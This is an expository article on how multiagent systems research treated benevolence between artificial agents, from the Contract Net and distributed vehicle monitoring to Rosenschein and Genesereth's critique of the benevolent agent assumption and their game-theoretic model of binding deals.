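# Benevolence as a design goal in multiagent systems research, and its relation to Cooperative AI

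## What benevolence means for an artificial agent

In multiagent systems research, benevolence is the disposition of one artificial agent to help another. This branch of artificial intelligence studies several programs acting in a shared environment, such as delivery robots in one building or scheduling assistants that arrange meetings for different people. Its first researchers, around 1980, generally assumed that agents would help each other, but others disputed this from 1984 on. The argument over where helpful behaviour should come from has continued through several generations of techniques and into Cooperative AI, a field named in 2020 that studies how AI can help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Some of the disagreement was verbal, because researchers used "benevolence" for at least three different properties.

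### Agents, principals and the field that studied them

In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, often for a person or an organisation. Researchers never agreed on an exact definition, but Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in their survey *Intelligent agents*, offered four properties that most people who used the term could accept. An agent works without direct intervention and has some control over its own actions (autonomy). It exchanges messages with other agents and perhaps with people (social ability), responds in good time to changes around it (reactivity), and takes the initiative towards its goals (pro-activeness). Both a calendar program and a robot can have all four properties.

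An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985), which named the "benevolent agent assumption", gives the example of an automated secretary that represents the desires of its owner, the principal, when it arranges a schedule with another secretary, human or automated. The two secretaries' principals may both want to meet but disagree about the time.

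Distributed artificial intelligence (DAI), which dates from the late 1970s, was the study of interacting AI programs. *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (Durfee and Rosenschein, 1994) describes two branches of it. Researchers in distributed problem solving started from a problem, such as merging the local maps of several sensing stations into one map of vehicle movements, and built a set of programs to solve it together. They had written the programs themselves, so they could count on each one to do its part. Researchers in multiagent systems, in the original, narrower sense of the term, started from the agents. Each agent had its own preferences and tried to get the most for itself, and the researchers asked under what conditions a group of them would still behave in some desirable way. Durfee and Rosenschein complained that people were already applying the term "multiagent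 systems" to almost any collection of interacting programs. From the mid-1990s, it was the name for the whole field.

### Three senses of benevolence

If three rival courier firms run delivery robots through the same office corridor and a carton falls in the way, a robot can steer around it and lose a little time, or stop and push it aside, which takes longer but clears the corridor for the robots behind. *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, by Mohamed and Huhns, uses nearly the same scenario twice, first with a robot that meets an obstacle while carrying nuclear waste to a dump, and then with drivers who come upon a mattress in the road.

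In the shared-goal sense, which Rosenschein and Genesereth had in mind, agents are benevolent when they have common or non-conflicting goals and therefore help one another. This definition concerns how the agents' goals relate and implies little about any single act. If every robot in the building had the goal that all parcels arrive on time, a robot would push the carton aside because that serves the goal, just as driving down the corridor does. The rival firms' robots have no such goal. Each has its own parcels to deliver, and where the firms compete on speed, a delay to one benefits another. Having non-conflicting goals is also a much weaker condition than having common ones, and too weak to get the carton moved, because a robot whose deliveries never interfere with the others' still has no reason to stop for them.

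It is also unclear how general a shared goal must be. Durfee and Rosenschein give the example of competitors who share the goal of holding a contest but have opposite goals about who wins. The courier firms similarly all want an open corridor, but each wants its own parcels through first.

In the compliance sense, an agent is benevolent if it does whatever another agent asks of it, provided it can. A compliant robot drives around the carton until a rival's robot asks it to clear the carton away, and it would give way at every door just as readily. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's observation that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that people want it to. Shoham's point was that this description adds nothing to a plain account of the wiring, but the switch would still count as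 benevolent in the compliance sense, which requires very little of an agent.

Wooldridge and Jennings, citing the 1985 paper, define benevolence as the absence of conflict between agents' goals, and infer ("therefore") that each agent will try to carry out any request it receives. This conflates the two senses, because agents without conflicting goals may still have reason to refuse a request. A robot that shares the goal of prompt delivery for everyone should refuse a mistaken request that would slow everyone down. Agents can also comply without having compatible goals. A firm's programmers can write a robot that grants every request from a competitor, to the firm's loss.

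Mohamed and Huhns define benevolence in the voluntary sense by four conditions. The agent helps without being commanded to, it intends the act to benefit its society, it expects no immediate reward, and it is pursuing a goal of its own, which the helpful act neither prevents nor advances. For example, a courier robot with time to spare stops to push a carton out of the way. If it is carrying an urgent parcel, it steers around the carton and is no less benevolent. Mohamed and Huhns give the similar example of a driver who leaves a mattress in the road because a passenger is having a heart attack.

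Mohamed and Huhns write of goodness, love and friendship as the source of benevolent acts, but in their simulator an agent decides whether to help by comparing the time it has left with the time it needs to finish. A benevolent agent removes obstacles only while it has more time than it needs, and after that it drives past them. They also argue that a benevolent agent gains in the long run from living in a society that does well, so the third condition rules out only a prompt return.

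Read strictly, the fourth condition excludes the first kind of robot altogether. A robot that has everyone's prompt delivery as its goal advances that goal when it clears the corridor, so its act is not benevolent in the voluntary sense. Each sense can hold while the other two fail:

| Robot | Shared-goal | Compliance | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same goal as every other robot, that all parcels arrive on time; clears the carton; ignores messages | yes | no | no |
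| Serves only its own firm; clears the carton when a rival's robot asks | no | yes | no |
| Serves only its own firm; clears the carton unasked if it has time; ignores messages | no | no | yes |

These differences can be hard to see from outside, because all three robots may push the same carton in the same way. Similarly, Durfee and Rosenschein observe that someone who only watches a whole system of agents cannot tell whether the agents were built to solve a common problem or each pursue their own interests.

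### Coordination, altruism and obedience

Coordination is how well the actions of a group of agents fit together. Huhns and Stephens, in *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, measure it by how far agents in a shared environment avoid unnecessary activity, for instance by competing less for resources and not blocking one another. Robots that all keep to the right are well coordinated even though none of them is helping another. Huhns and Stephens call coordination cooperation when the agents are not antagonists, and negotiation when they are competitors or simply self-interested.

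Helpful agents can also coordinate badly. Durfee and Rosenschein compare them to people who get in each other's way while trying to be useful, and conclude that benevolence "is no assurance of cooperation". In *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, Durfee says that agents solving problems as a group need both coherence, meaning that they want to work together, and competence, meaning that they know how to. Benevolence provides coherence at most, so two robots that both stop to move a carton may still push it from opposite sides.

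Altruism, in ordinary usage, means giving something up for somebody else's benefit. An agent that is benevolent in the shared-goal sense need not give anything up, because helping the others serves its own goal. The voluntary sense is closer to altruism, and Mohamed and Huhns, who call this behaviour benevolence, remark that some scholars in other fields called it "altruism". Their own agent gives up some time but never its goal, whereas a thoroughgoing altruist would clear the carton even if that made the urgent parcel late.

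Obedience is the easiest of the three to confuse with benevolence because it is so close to benevolence in the compliance sense. A robot is obedient when it does what its principal tells it to do, and the principal has some standing to give the order. A robot that is benevolent in the compliance sense does what any agent asks, including a rival's robots. A robot can therefore obey its own firm perfectly and ignore requests from anyone else. If the firm orders it to keep the corridor clear, the robots behind it benefit, but it is acting on a command and so fails the first of the four conditions for voluntary benevolence.

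### Payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether it makes sense for an agent to help depends on what each party stands to gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents these gains and losses in a payoff table. One agent picks a row while the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the value of the outcome to the row agent, then to the column agent. A cell that reads "2, 5" gives the row agent 2 and the column agent 5. Rosenschein and Genesereth, who used these tables to describe dealings between programs, note that utility theory does not ordinarily allow comparisons between one party's numbers and another's, so the 5 does not show that the column agent is better off.

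A self-interested agent acts to maximise its own payoff, whatever that payoff measures. It might measure money or parcels delivered, and could even count parcels delivered by other firms, so a self-interested agent is not necessarily selfish.

In a situation of common interest, the agents rank the outcomes in the same order, so neither gains by hindering the other. One table in the 1985 paper gives both agents 7 if both take the first action, 6 if both take the second, and 5 or 4 if they choose differently. Coordination is harder when several outcomes tie for best. Two robots that meet head-on, for example, can pass if both keep left or if both keep right, but good will does not determine which side they choose. They need a message or a standing rule, and Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest that the rule can be as simple as giving the first action on a list to the agent whose name comes first.

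Pure conflict is the opposite case, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Two robots with flat batteries that share one charging point are roughly in that position, and no bargain over the next hour's charge can leave both better off.

Most dealings are mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The two secretaries with one meeting to schedule are an example. Rosenschein and Genesereth add a military example in which autonomous vehicles from opposing armies may each benefit from avoiding combat for a time.

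The best-known mixed-motive situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs of the 1985 paper, the row agent's first, it looks like this:

| | Column agent cooperates | Column agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The row agent does better by defecting whatever the column agent does, so game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. The same reasoning applies to the column agent, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This argument assumes that the agents meet only once, that neither agent's choice affects the other's, and that neither can make a binding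 promise. Rosenschein and Genesereth asked what changes when agents can make binding promises.

The corridor can have the same structure. In Mohamed and Huhns's simulator, an agent by default loses 10 units of time when it removes an obstacle and 5 when it avoids one. Suppose that three robots, one from each firm, each come first upon a different carton and later meet any cartons the other two have left. If all three clear their cartons, each loses 10 units. If none does, each loses 15, or 5 at each carton. A robot that steers around its first carton while the other two clear theirs loses only 5, and a robot that clears its carton while the others steer around theirs loses 20. Whatever the others do, a robot saves itself 5 units by steering around its first carton, so three self-interested robots lose 15 each when they could have lost 10. With only two robots, each loses 10 whether both clear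 or neither does. Clearing a carton therefore saves the group time only if at least two other robots would otherwise have to steer around it.

A designer can address the dilemma by changing either the agents or the payoffs they face. If each agent values the other's payoff as much as its own, it adds the two numbers in every cell and gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one side cooperates, and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperation now dominates, and the agents have a common interest. This addition assumes that the two agents' payoffs are comparable, which utility theory does not guarantee. Alternatively, the designer can leave the agents unchanged and fine them more than 2 points for every defection. The fine lowers the payoff of 5 below 3 and the payoff of 1 below 0, so even an agent that cares nothing for the other will cooperate.

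Durfee and Rosenschein saw the same divide between the two branches of DAI. Researchers in distributed problem solving generally assumed that they could design in whatever dispositions the system needed, such as honesty and willingness to take on tasks. Researchers in multiagent systems assumed only that each agent would maximise its own payoff, and looked for incentives or environments that would produce those dispositions. A single firm can take the first approach with its own fleet because it writes all the code. But Huhns and Stephens observe that multiagent environments typically have no central designer, and in the shared corridor a firm that builds helpful robots may only be saving time for its rivals. The central question in the history of the subject is therefore whether to build helpfulness into agents or to get helpful behaviour from agents that lack that disposition.

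## Distributed problem solving and built-in cooperation, 1978 to 1987

Researchers designed the programs in the first distributed AI systems to help one another. A typical project started from one problem that was too large or too widely spread for a single computer. One team wrote every program in the network, so the team took the programs' helpfulness for granted.

Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, made the assumption of benevolence explicit. The machines in a distributed problem solver share a single task and have no other roles. Davis and Smith could therefore treat cooperation as "benevolent problem solving behavior" and ask how systems entirely willing to accommodate one another could work as an effective team. They set aside the question of how to enforce cooperation between incompatible parties. They contrasted distributed problem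 solving with distributed processing, where an organisation links machines that already have separate jobs, such as payroll and order entry. Linking those machines raises political as well as technical problems, and cooperation becomes a compromise between conflicting wishes.

All the machines in such a network had the same principal, so researchers could assume they would cooperate, but coordinating them was still hard. Davis and Smith hoped that coordinating twenty medium-sized machines would be easier than building one machine twenty times as large, but each machine, or node, would have information about only part of the problem. Nodes with full information about each other's work could avoid duplicating or undoing it. However, computers produced data much faster than they could send it over long distances, so constantly updating every node was impractical. A central controller would have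 become a bottleneck, and its failure would have stopped the whole system. Each node therefore had to choose its work using local information, and choices that were sensible locally could still leave the system badly organised.

### The Contract Net

The best-known early method for dividing up the work was the Contract Net, which Reid Smith, a Canadian defence researcher, introduced in a conference paper, *The Contract Net* (1977), and specified fully in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). Nodes with tasks to hand out and idle nodes looking for tasks find suitable matches by exchanging messages modelled on the negotiation of a business contract. The node that hands out a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is its contractor. These roles apply to one task at a time, and a node often manages some tasks while it works on others.

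Smith's main example comes from a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 can process data but has no sensors, so it needs signals from other nodes. It begins by broadcasting an announcement that describes the task and gives node 25's position. The announcement also lists the conditions for bidding (a node must have a sensor and be in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.

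Each sensor node that meets the conditions ranks the announcement against any others it has received. For this task a node prefers the nearest manager, because communication over a shorter distance is likely to cause fewer problems. Just before the deadline, node 42 sends node 25 a bid with its position and a list of its three sensors, two of type S and one of type T. The bid contains no price, and node 25 accepts the information in it as true.

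Node 25 then compares the bids by its own criteria, looking for contractors that are well spread over the area and have a suitable variety of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from the two type S sensors only. If no bid had been good enough, it could have waited and announced the task again. Node 42 then reports interim or final results, and node 25 can end the contract early if it no longer needs the work. A contractor may also split its task and announce the pieces, becoming their manager. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again.

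A node in the Contract Net can pass over an announcement in favour of a better one, so it is not benevolent in the compliance sense. It is helpful because it shares a goal with the other nodes. The system's user writes the procedures by which nodes rank announcements and managers rank bids, and writes both to solve the network's one problem. As Durfee and Rosenschein point out, agents in the Contract Net do tasks for one another without considering why they should want to.

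### Honest bids and poor assignments

Even so, honest and willing nodes can divide the work badly. Suppose nodes A, B and C belong to a network that tracks aircraft. A announces a routine task, the reanalysis of the morning's recordings, and B and C, both idle, bid for it. On a scale from 0 to 1, A rates B's bid at .8 and C's at .9, because C has the best signal-processing hardware, so C gets the contract. A minute later, B picks up an unknown aircraft and announces an urgent task, to work out the aircraft's position, which B cannot do with its own equipment. B would rate C at .8 for this task, but C is busy, and only idle nodes bid in Smith's implementation. A is free, so it bids, and B rates the bid at .2. B cannot wait, so it gives the urgent task to A.

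| Node | Rating for A's routine task | Rating for B's urgent task |
|---|---|---|
| A | manager | .2 |
| B | .8 | manager |
| C | .9 | .8 |

If B had taken the recordings, C would have been free for the aircraft, and both tasks would have gone to nodes with a rating of .8. No node acted selfishly or gave false information. A chose the better of two bids and could not have known that an urgent task was about to appear.

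B has few ways to fix this. It can request an immediate reply from the other nodes and learn that C is busy, but only A, as the manager of C's contract, can end that contract. B could also skip the bidding and send the task straight to C, but C would queue it behind the recordings. Smith recognised that urgent tasks could get stuck behind less important ones and considered letting nodes interrupt their current work. He found it difficult to choose criteria for interruptions and to express them in the nodes' shared language. He thought a single priority number would not generally work, because it assumes that all nodes agree on what makes a task important.

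The ratings in this example come from a case that Davis and Smith used to show that the problem does not depend on bad timing. In their version, two managers announce tasks at the same time, and contractors X and Y bid on both. The first manager rates X at .9 and Y at .8, while the second rates X at .8 and Y at .2. Both prefer X, but it may be better overall for the first to take Y, because it loses only .1 and the second gains .6. (This comparison assumes that the managers' ratings are on a common scale, which a single designer can arrange.) However, neither manager sees the other's ratings. Both may even award their tasks to X, since bids in Smith's implementation are binding, and X would then do the tasks one after the other while Y stood idle.

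Davis and Smith remark in a footnote that this looks like a variety of the prisoner's dilemma, but the resemblance is slight. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting even if it knows all of the other's payoffs. Here the managers are working on the same problem, so if the first one knew the second one's ratings, it would have no reason to hold on to X. The managers lack this information, and Davis and Smith thought that supplying it before every award would trade one inefficiency for another, because the many extra messages would cause delays and clog the channel.

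They did not think the losses were large. They aimed for an appropriate match of tasks to nodes rather than the best possible one, and in a small set of experiments imperfect matching did not seriously reduce the network's overall performance. How much it matters depends on the application. A slightly slow contractor may hardly matter when many similar tasks are being shared out, but a poor match matters a good deal when one task is urgent and only one node can do it well.

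### Functionally accurate, cooperative systems

Contracting suits problems that divide into fairly independent pieces, each large enough to be worth handing out. Many sensing problems do not divide this way. A node that monitors one stretch of road receives noisy and incomplete data, and often cannot interpret it without knowing what neighbouring nodes have detected.

Around 1980, Victor Lesser of the University of Massachusetts and his colleagues Lee Erman and Daniel Corkill developed a different approach for such problems, called "functionally accurate, cooperative". Each node forms a tentative interpretation of its own data, sends parts of it to other nodes, and revises it when their results arrive. At any moment some nodes may have mistaken interpretations that contradict those of others, but the system is functionally accurate if it eventually reaches the correct answer. Lesser's group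 argued that processors' views did not need to be consistent with one another at all times. Designers of parallel systems usually tried to maintain that consistency, which requires heavy communication.

Durfee's (1992) survey of distributed AI, *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, identifies the assumptions behind the approach. Messages must mean the same thing to every node, and nodes with the same information must draw the same conclusions. A team that programs all the nodes can ensure both. The nodes must also share their results voluntarily, without expecting anything in return. This is benevolence in the shared-goal sense, because they all share the goal of completing the overall picture.

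*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) describes the simulator that was the group's main experimental tool. Its simulated nodes received sensor data about vehicles moving through an area, and each built a map of the movements in its own part. The nodes exchanged partial results, and in some experiments also their goals, to try to combine these local maps into one map of the whole area. Experimenters could vary the errors in the input data and where they occurred, the arrangement of the nodes, and the properties of the communication channel. They could also vary how well the nodes interpreted data and chose what to work on next.

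According to Durfee and Rosenschein, the researchers most often measured response time, the time the network took to produce a correct account of the vehicle movements. They also looked at how much the nodes communicated and how well the network coped with noisy data, lost or delayed messages and the failure of some nodes. These were demanding tests of coordination, but they did not test the nodes' willingness to help, which the researchers had built in and, with few exceptions, left unchanged.

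### How helpful nodes distracted one another

Willing nodes in the testbed could slow each other down by sending superfluous results or by drawing one another away from important work. Suppose one node monitors the western half of an area and another the eastern half. A real vehicle is driving from west to east, and echoes in the west look like a second vehicle on a parallel course. The western node has more readings for the false track than for the real one, so it sends the false track to the eastern node. The eastern node then drops its analysis of the real vehicle and searches its data for a continuation that does not exist. Meanwhile, the western node is waiting for a result from the east that could have shown which track was real.

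The western node sent its best interpretation to help and did not deceive anyone. The eastern node would have been less easily distracted if it had been less accommodating. With enough exchanges, the two may still produce the correct map, as the functionally accurate approach requires, but it will be late.

One remedy was to give each node a role in an organisation. In Corkill and Lesser's 1983 scheme, every node knows its own responsibilities and interests and those of the others. It sends each result to the nodes whose interests cover it, and may do anything its role permits. In the two-node example, the designer might make each node responsible for its own half and tell both to exchange only tracks that come close to the boundary. The eastern node would then receive fewer messages and would have a standing reason to finish tracking its own vehicle first. Durfee notes that broad roles make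 an organisation flexible, but that if they are too broad, the nodes' work becomes incoherent again. Narrow roles limit flexibility, because a node that may work only on its own half cannot help when all the traffic is in the other.

Corkill also studied how far a node should be directed by the goals that other nodes send it, and how far by its own judgement. A node directed entirely by other nodes' goals comes close to benevolence in the compliance sense. Experimenters could adjust compliance in the testbed to improve the network's performance, but more compliance was not always better. The eastern node in the example goes wrong because it gives its neighbour's message priority over its own work.

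A designer who fixes roles in advance cannot know where vehicles will appear. Edmund Durfee and Lesser therefore developed partial global planning in the later 1980s, which lets nodes adjust their division of labour as they work. Each node plans its own work and exchanges information about its plan with others. It combines what it receives into a partial global plan, a picture of what some group of nodes is doing together. It then changes its own activities to fit, assuming that the others will make compatible changes. It revises the partial global plan when new data arrive or when it learns that another node's plans have changed.

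With this method, the western node would send its neighbour its plan to work on both tracks and the strip along the boundary. The eastern node could then leave the strip to the western node and analyse the real vehicle first, because an early result on that vehicle would help the western node discard the false track. Neither node needs a complete view of the network or orders from a controller.

Planning of this kind takes time and messages that nodes could have used to monitor vehicles. A node that changes its plan whenever its data change is also hard for others to plan around, but one that keeps to its announced plan may miss something important. Durfee and Lesser accepted some inconsistency between the nodes' plans because they thought that, past a certain point, reaching full agreement would use more resources than it saved.

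Durfee and Rosenschein's warning that benevolence does not guarantee cooperation drew on this experience with contracting and vehicle monitoring. The builders of these systems concluded that making agents helpful left most of the coordination work undone, and they concentrated on other requirements, such as deciding which node should receive a result and when a local plan should give way to a joint one. Specifying the common goal more carefully was not enough either. In Durfee's example, specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing all want to make a good and profitable car, but they may disagree about how to do it because each interprets the goal with different knowledge and preferences.

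### Lies, refusals and payments

A node in the Contract Net could send a false bid. If C had claimed hardware it did not have, A would have given it the contract, because managers judge bids by their contents. But no node stood to gain by winning a contract, so a false bid could only result from a fault. The vehicle-monitoring network also treated a false track as an error, which the nodes might correct by comparing it with other results. A liar, unlike a faulty sensor, chooses the falsehood that benefits it, which requires an interest that the other nodes do not share. The designers of these systems gave no node such an interest.

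Nodes could refuse work only in limited ways. A node could decline to bid, and when a manager skipped the bidding and sent it a task directly, it could send back a refusal with a reason. Smith lists two reasons, that the node does not meet the conditions for the task or that it lacks the procedures for it. The user could write other criteria for particular tasks, but by default an eligible node with the right procedures accepted. A node that was awarded a task after ordinary bidding could not refuse it. Smith considered allowing refusal here but objected that it would add at least one message to every transaction. He treated refusal as a question of message traffic, since a node had no reason to turn down work because someone else would benefit.

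The Contract Net used the vocabulary of bids and contracts, but managers did not pay contractors. A bid listed a node's capabilities, and an award supplied the data needed to start the task. Prices would have served no purpose because the nodes had no separate gains and losses. Researchers added prices in the 1990s, when they adapted the Contract Net for agents with different owners. Some years earlier, critics had begun to attack the assumption that agents would work for nothing.

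## The benevolence assumption named and disputed, 1984 to 1994

The criticism came from a group at Stanford University. In *Cooperation without Communication* (1984), Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein asked how agents with different goals could work together if they could not exchange messages. In a December 1984 report, which became a 1985 conference paper, Rosenschein and Genesereth let the agents communicate and make binding promises.

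### The charge and its examples

Rosenschein and Genesereth wrote that virtually all DAI researchers had given their agents identical or compatible goals. Some studied how agents could best help one another with a common task. Others, such as Michael Georgeff, studied how agents with separate goals could avoid interfering with each other when they shared resources. DAI researchers had set out to correct the habit in AI of studying one agent alone in its world, but Rosenschein and Genesereth thought the assumption of compatible goals was a new simplification that severely limited where the results applied.

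They called the simplification the benevolent agent assumption. Their description covered more than goals, since they wrote that agents also trade data and hypotheses and carry out tasks that others request. This combines the shared-goal sense of benevolence with the compliance sense, which may be why later authors did not distinguish the two.

Their examples differ in how far the agents' interests diverge. Besides the automated secretaries and the enemy vehicles that may both gain from a truce, they described military vehicles from two battalions or two allied armies, which have different goals but expect some cooperation. They also described robots building a space station. The robots all want the station finished, but each has its own task, and minor conflicts arise when one runs low on fuel or an object drifts away.

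The space station is the weakest case against benevolence. If two robots both want the station finished and both need the last of the fuel, they can compare their tasks and give the fuel to the more urgent one. Their interests conflict only if their designer has told each to value its own task above the station. For this example, Rosenschein and Genesereth claimed only that a general method for resolving conflicts might cope better with events that nobody could fully predict. The vehicles and secretaries are stronger cases because they serve different principals, and no designer can give them a common goal.

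### Moves, offers and deals

In the 1985 model, two or more agents face a payoff table. Each agent picks a move, which for two agents means a row or a column of the table, and at the same time submits an offer group, the set of cells it is willing to accept. A cell specifies what every agent does, so an offer amounts to a promise to make a certain move if the others make certain moves.

The deal consists of the cells that appear in every agent's offer group. If there is only one such cell, the agents must carry it out. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one and tells the agents, who must carry it out. If there are none, each agent makes the move it picked at the start. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can both offer "both keep left" and "both keep right", and the arbiter picks one so that they can pass each other. The earlier work, which assumed no communication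 between agents, could not solve this case.

Rosenschein and Genesereth judged whether offers are rational using pay(*i*, *m*, *O*), the set of payoffs that agent *i* might receive if it picks move *m* and submits offer group *O*. It is a set because the agent does not know what the others will do. An offer group *O* is irrational if, for some move *m* and some other offer group *O′*, every payoff in pay(*i*, *m*, *O*) is lower than every payoff in pay(*i*, *m*, *O′*). Similarly, a move is irrational if, without a deal, every payoff it might yield is lower than every payoff some other move might yield.

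These definitions rule out very little until the agent assumes something about the others. In the prisoner's dilemma without a deal, an agent may get 5 or 1 if it defects, and 3 or 0 if it cooperates. Since cooperating may yield 3 and defecting may yield only 1, the definition does not exclude cooperation. The usual argument for defection works only if the agent also assumes that the other's move does not depend on its own.

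Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore listed several assumptions that an agent might make about the others' moves and offers. Under minimal rationality, the others may be choosing at random. Under separate rationality, they choose rationally. Under unique rationality, their choices are settled in advance, whatever the agent does. Individual rationality combines the separate and unique assumptions. They also described a consistency rule called monotonic satisfaction, which requires an agent that offers one cell to offer every other cell that gives it at least as high a payoff.

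They then proved that an agent can always rationally offer the cell that gives it the highest payoff. If it makes the unique assumption about offers, it can leave out any other cell whose payoff to it is no higher than some move would guarantee it without a deal. If it makes the individual assumption, it can also leave out any cell that is worse for everybody than some other cell.

The assumptions matter because a strange enough opponent can make it worthwhile to offer a bad deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagined an opponent that accepts an agent's favourite deal only if the agent also offers a deal it values little, and otherwise accepts nothing. An agent that sensibly left out the worse deal would lose its favourite.

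### How binding promises resolve the prisoner's dilemma

The proof for the prisoner's dilemma requires both agents to know that both make the individual assumption about offers. The row agent starts with its best outcome, in which it defects and the column agent cooperates. Offering this outcome, which gives it a payoff of 5, is always rational. It leaves out the outcome in which it cooperates and the column agent defects, because that gives it 0 and it can be sure of at least 1 by defecting without a deal. It also leaves out mutual defection, because mutual cooperation gives both agents more.

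It still has to decide whether to offer mutual cooperation, which pays 3. The column agent can reason in the same way, so it will not offer the outcome that pays it 0, and this is the one that the row agent likes best. If the row agent offers only its favourite, there will be no deal. Both will fall back on defection and get 1. If it adds mutual cooperation to its offer group, it may get 3 and risks nothing, because the offer binds it only if the column agent has made the same offer. The column agent reaches the same conclusion, and their offer groups look like this:

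| Outcome | Row agent's payoff | Column agent's payoff | Row agent offers it | Column agent offers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the row agent defects | 5 | 0 | yes | no |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Only the column agent defects | 0 | 5 | no | yes |

Mutual cooperation is the only outcome on both lists, so it becomes the deal. Neither agent cares about the other's payoff, and each would still have preferred to defect while the other cooperated.

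### Enforcement in place of benevolence

Rosenschein and Genesereth remarked that with communication there is no dilemma, but this is true in their model only because it stipulates that agents carry out their deals. If the agents exchanged the same offers and nothing enforced the result, the row agent would gain by breaking its agreement to cooperate. It would get 5 instead of 3 if its partner kept the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner broke it too. Both agents would defect. They therefore have to rely on whatever enforces the deal, whereas nodes in a distributed problem solver could rely on each other because they had the same goal.

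The model does not specify what makes promises binding, and enforcement would be much easier to arrange in some of the examples than in others. Two automated secretaries in one company have owners who can complain to the same manager. Allied vehicles have commanders who can hold each other to an agreement. Two enemy vehicles that arrange a truce have no shared authority above them, and either can resume firing as soon as it sees an advantage. Binding promises are therefore hardest to secure between enemies, where benevolence is also least plausible.

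Agents also help each other less under binding deals than they would if they shared goals. In the example of the three rival delivery robots in an office corridor, a robot loses 10 units of time by clearing a carton and 5 by steering around it. The first robot to reach a carton can save the other two 5 units each by clearing it, but loses 5 more units itself than if it had steered around. A robot that shared the goal of prompt delivery with the others would clear the carton, because the group would lose 10 units instead of 15. A self-interested robot has no reason to offer to clear it, since the others have nothing to give in return.

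The robots can do better if each will be the first to reach one carton and all three know this. Rosenschein and Genesereth showed how to treat a fixed number of encounters, with known payoffs, as one larger game whose deals cover all of them. Each robot would still most prefer to steer around its own carton while the others clear theirs, but the others gain nothing from that deal and will not offer it. The only deal all three offer is to clear every carton, which takes each robot less time than if none were cleared. The method requires the robots to know in advance which encounters are coming, and each must add up its own payoffs across them. Rosenschein and Genesereth noted that utility theory does not strictly permit this addition.

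Even with enforcement, agents can fail to reach a deal because each holds out for more. Rosenschein and Genesereth's example is the game of chicken, in which the agents can agree on 3 each or on either of two lopsided outcomes that pay one agent 5 and the other 2. If both accept any outcome that pays them at least 2, the arbiter picks one of the three at random, and each agent gets 3.33 on average. But an agent that expects the other to accept all three does best to offer only the outcome that pays it 5. If both do this, their offers do not overlap and there is no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth recognized this as a prisoner's dilemma in the choice of offers.

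Their remedy was to let an agent offer several outcomes as a package that the other must match exactly. For example, an agent could offer both lopsided outcomes, with a fair random draw to choose between them. To settle which package two agents would choose, they sometimes also assumed "similar bargainers", meaning each agent expects the other to accept any payoff it would accept itself. This assumption requires the two agents' payoffs to be comparable, and it makes each agent's choice depend on believing that the other resembles it. The Stanford group had already needed a similar belief to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without communication.

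### Agents that assume others reason as they do

Without messages, rational agents may fail to coordinate even when they agree on what would be best. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's common-interest table, both agents get 7 if they both take the first action and 6 if they both take the second. An agent should take the first action only if it expects the other to do the same, and individual rationality does not guarantee that. In a companion report of 1984, the Stanford group added an assumption they called informed rationality, under which each agent assumes that the other will respond rationally to whatever it does, as though the other could see its move. The agent then expects 7 from the first action and 6 from the second, so it takes the first.

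Informed rationality does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the rational response to either move is to defect. Each agent therefore expects the other to defect, which gives it 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. The group needed a stronger assumption, which Durfee summarises in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*. An agent tempted to defect reasons that the others are just like it and will act as it does. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3, and mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, so it cooperates.

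This argument requires neither good will nor enforcement, but it drops the premise that the other agent's choice is independent of one's own. The usual case for defection depends on that premise. If the other agent's move is already settled, defecting gives a higher payoff, however similar the two agents are. Defenders of the argument must claim that an agent can infer from its own decision what a sufficiently similar agent will decide.

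The assumption is true for two copies of one program with the same inputs, but it is much less secure for two programs from different firms. If one firm learns that the other's secretary cooperates with any program it classifies as similar, it can build a secretary that passes for a similar one, defects, and collects 5. The assumption is safest when one designer has written both agents, but that designer could have given them a common goal instead.

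### Replies from distributed problem solving

The researchers whom Rosenschein and Genesereth criticised did not think their nodes were as compliant as the criticism implied. Corkill and Lesser, in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, described nodes that follow a strategic plan for the network but must also use their own perception of what work is appropriate. Durfee, Lesser and Corkill (1987), in *Coherent Cooperation Among Communicating Problem Solvers*, studied agents that have only a limited view of the overall task, cannot communicate freely and have no controller to coordinate them. Under these conditions, two nodes with the same goal can disagree about what it requires.

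The same three researchers, Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, answered the charge in a 1989 survey, *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*. They wrote that cooperation "does not assume benevolence between nodes". In their account, nodes work together because their environment demands it, despite having different viewpoints and goals. They also listed some independence among the aims of cooperation. A node should not discard important local information just because it contradicts the interpretation the rest of the network prefers, since the network may be wrong. Rosenschein and Genesereth had acknowledged that Lesser and Corkill saw the value of such scepticism among agents with a common goal.

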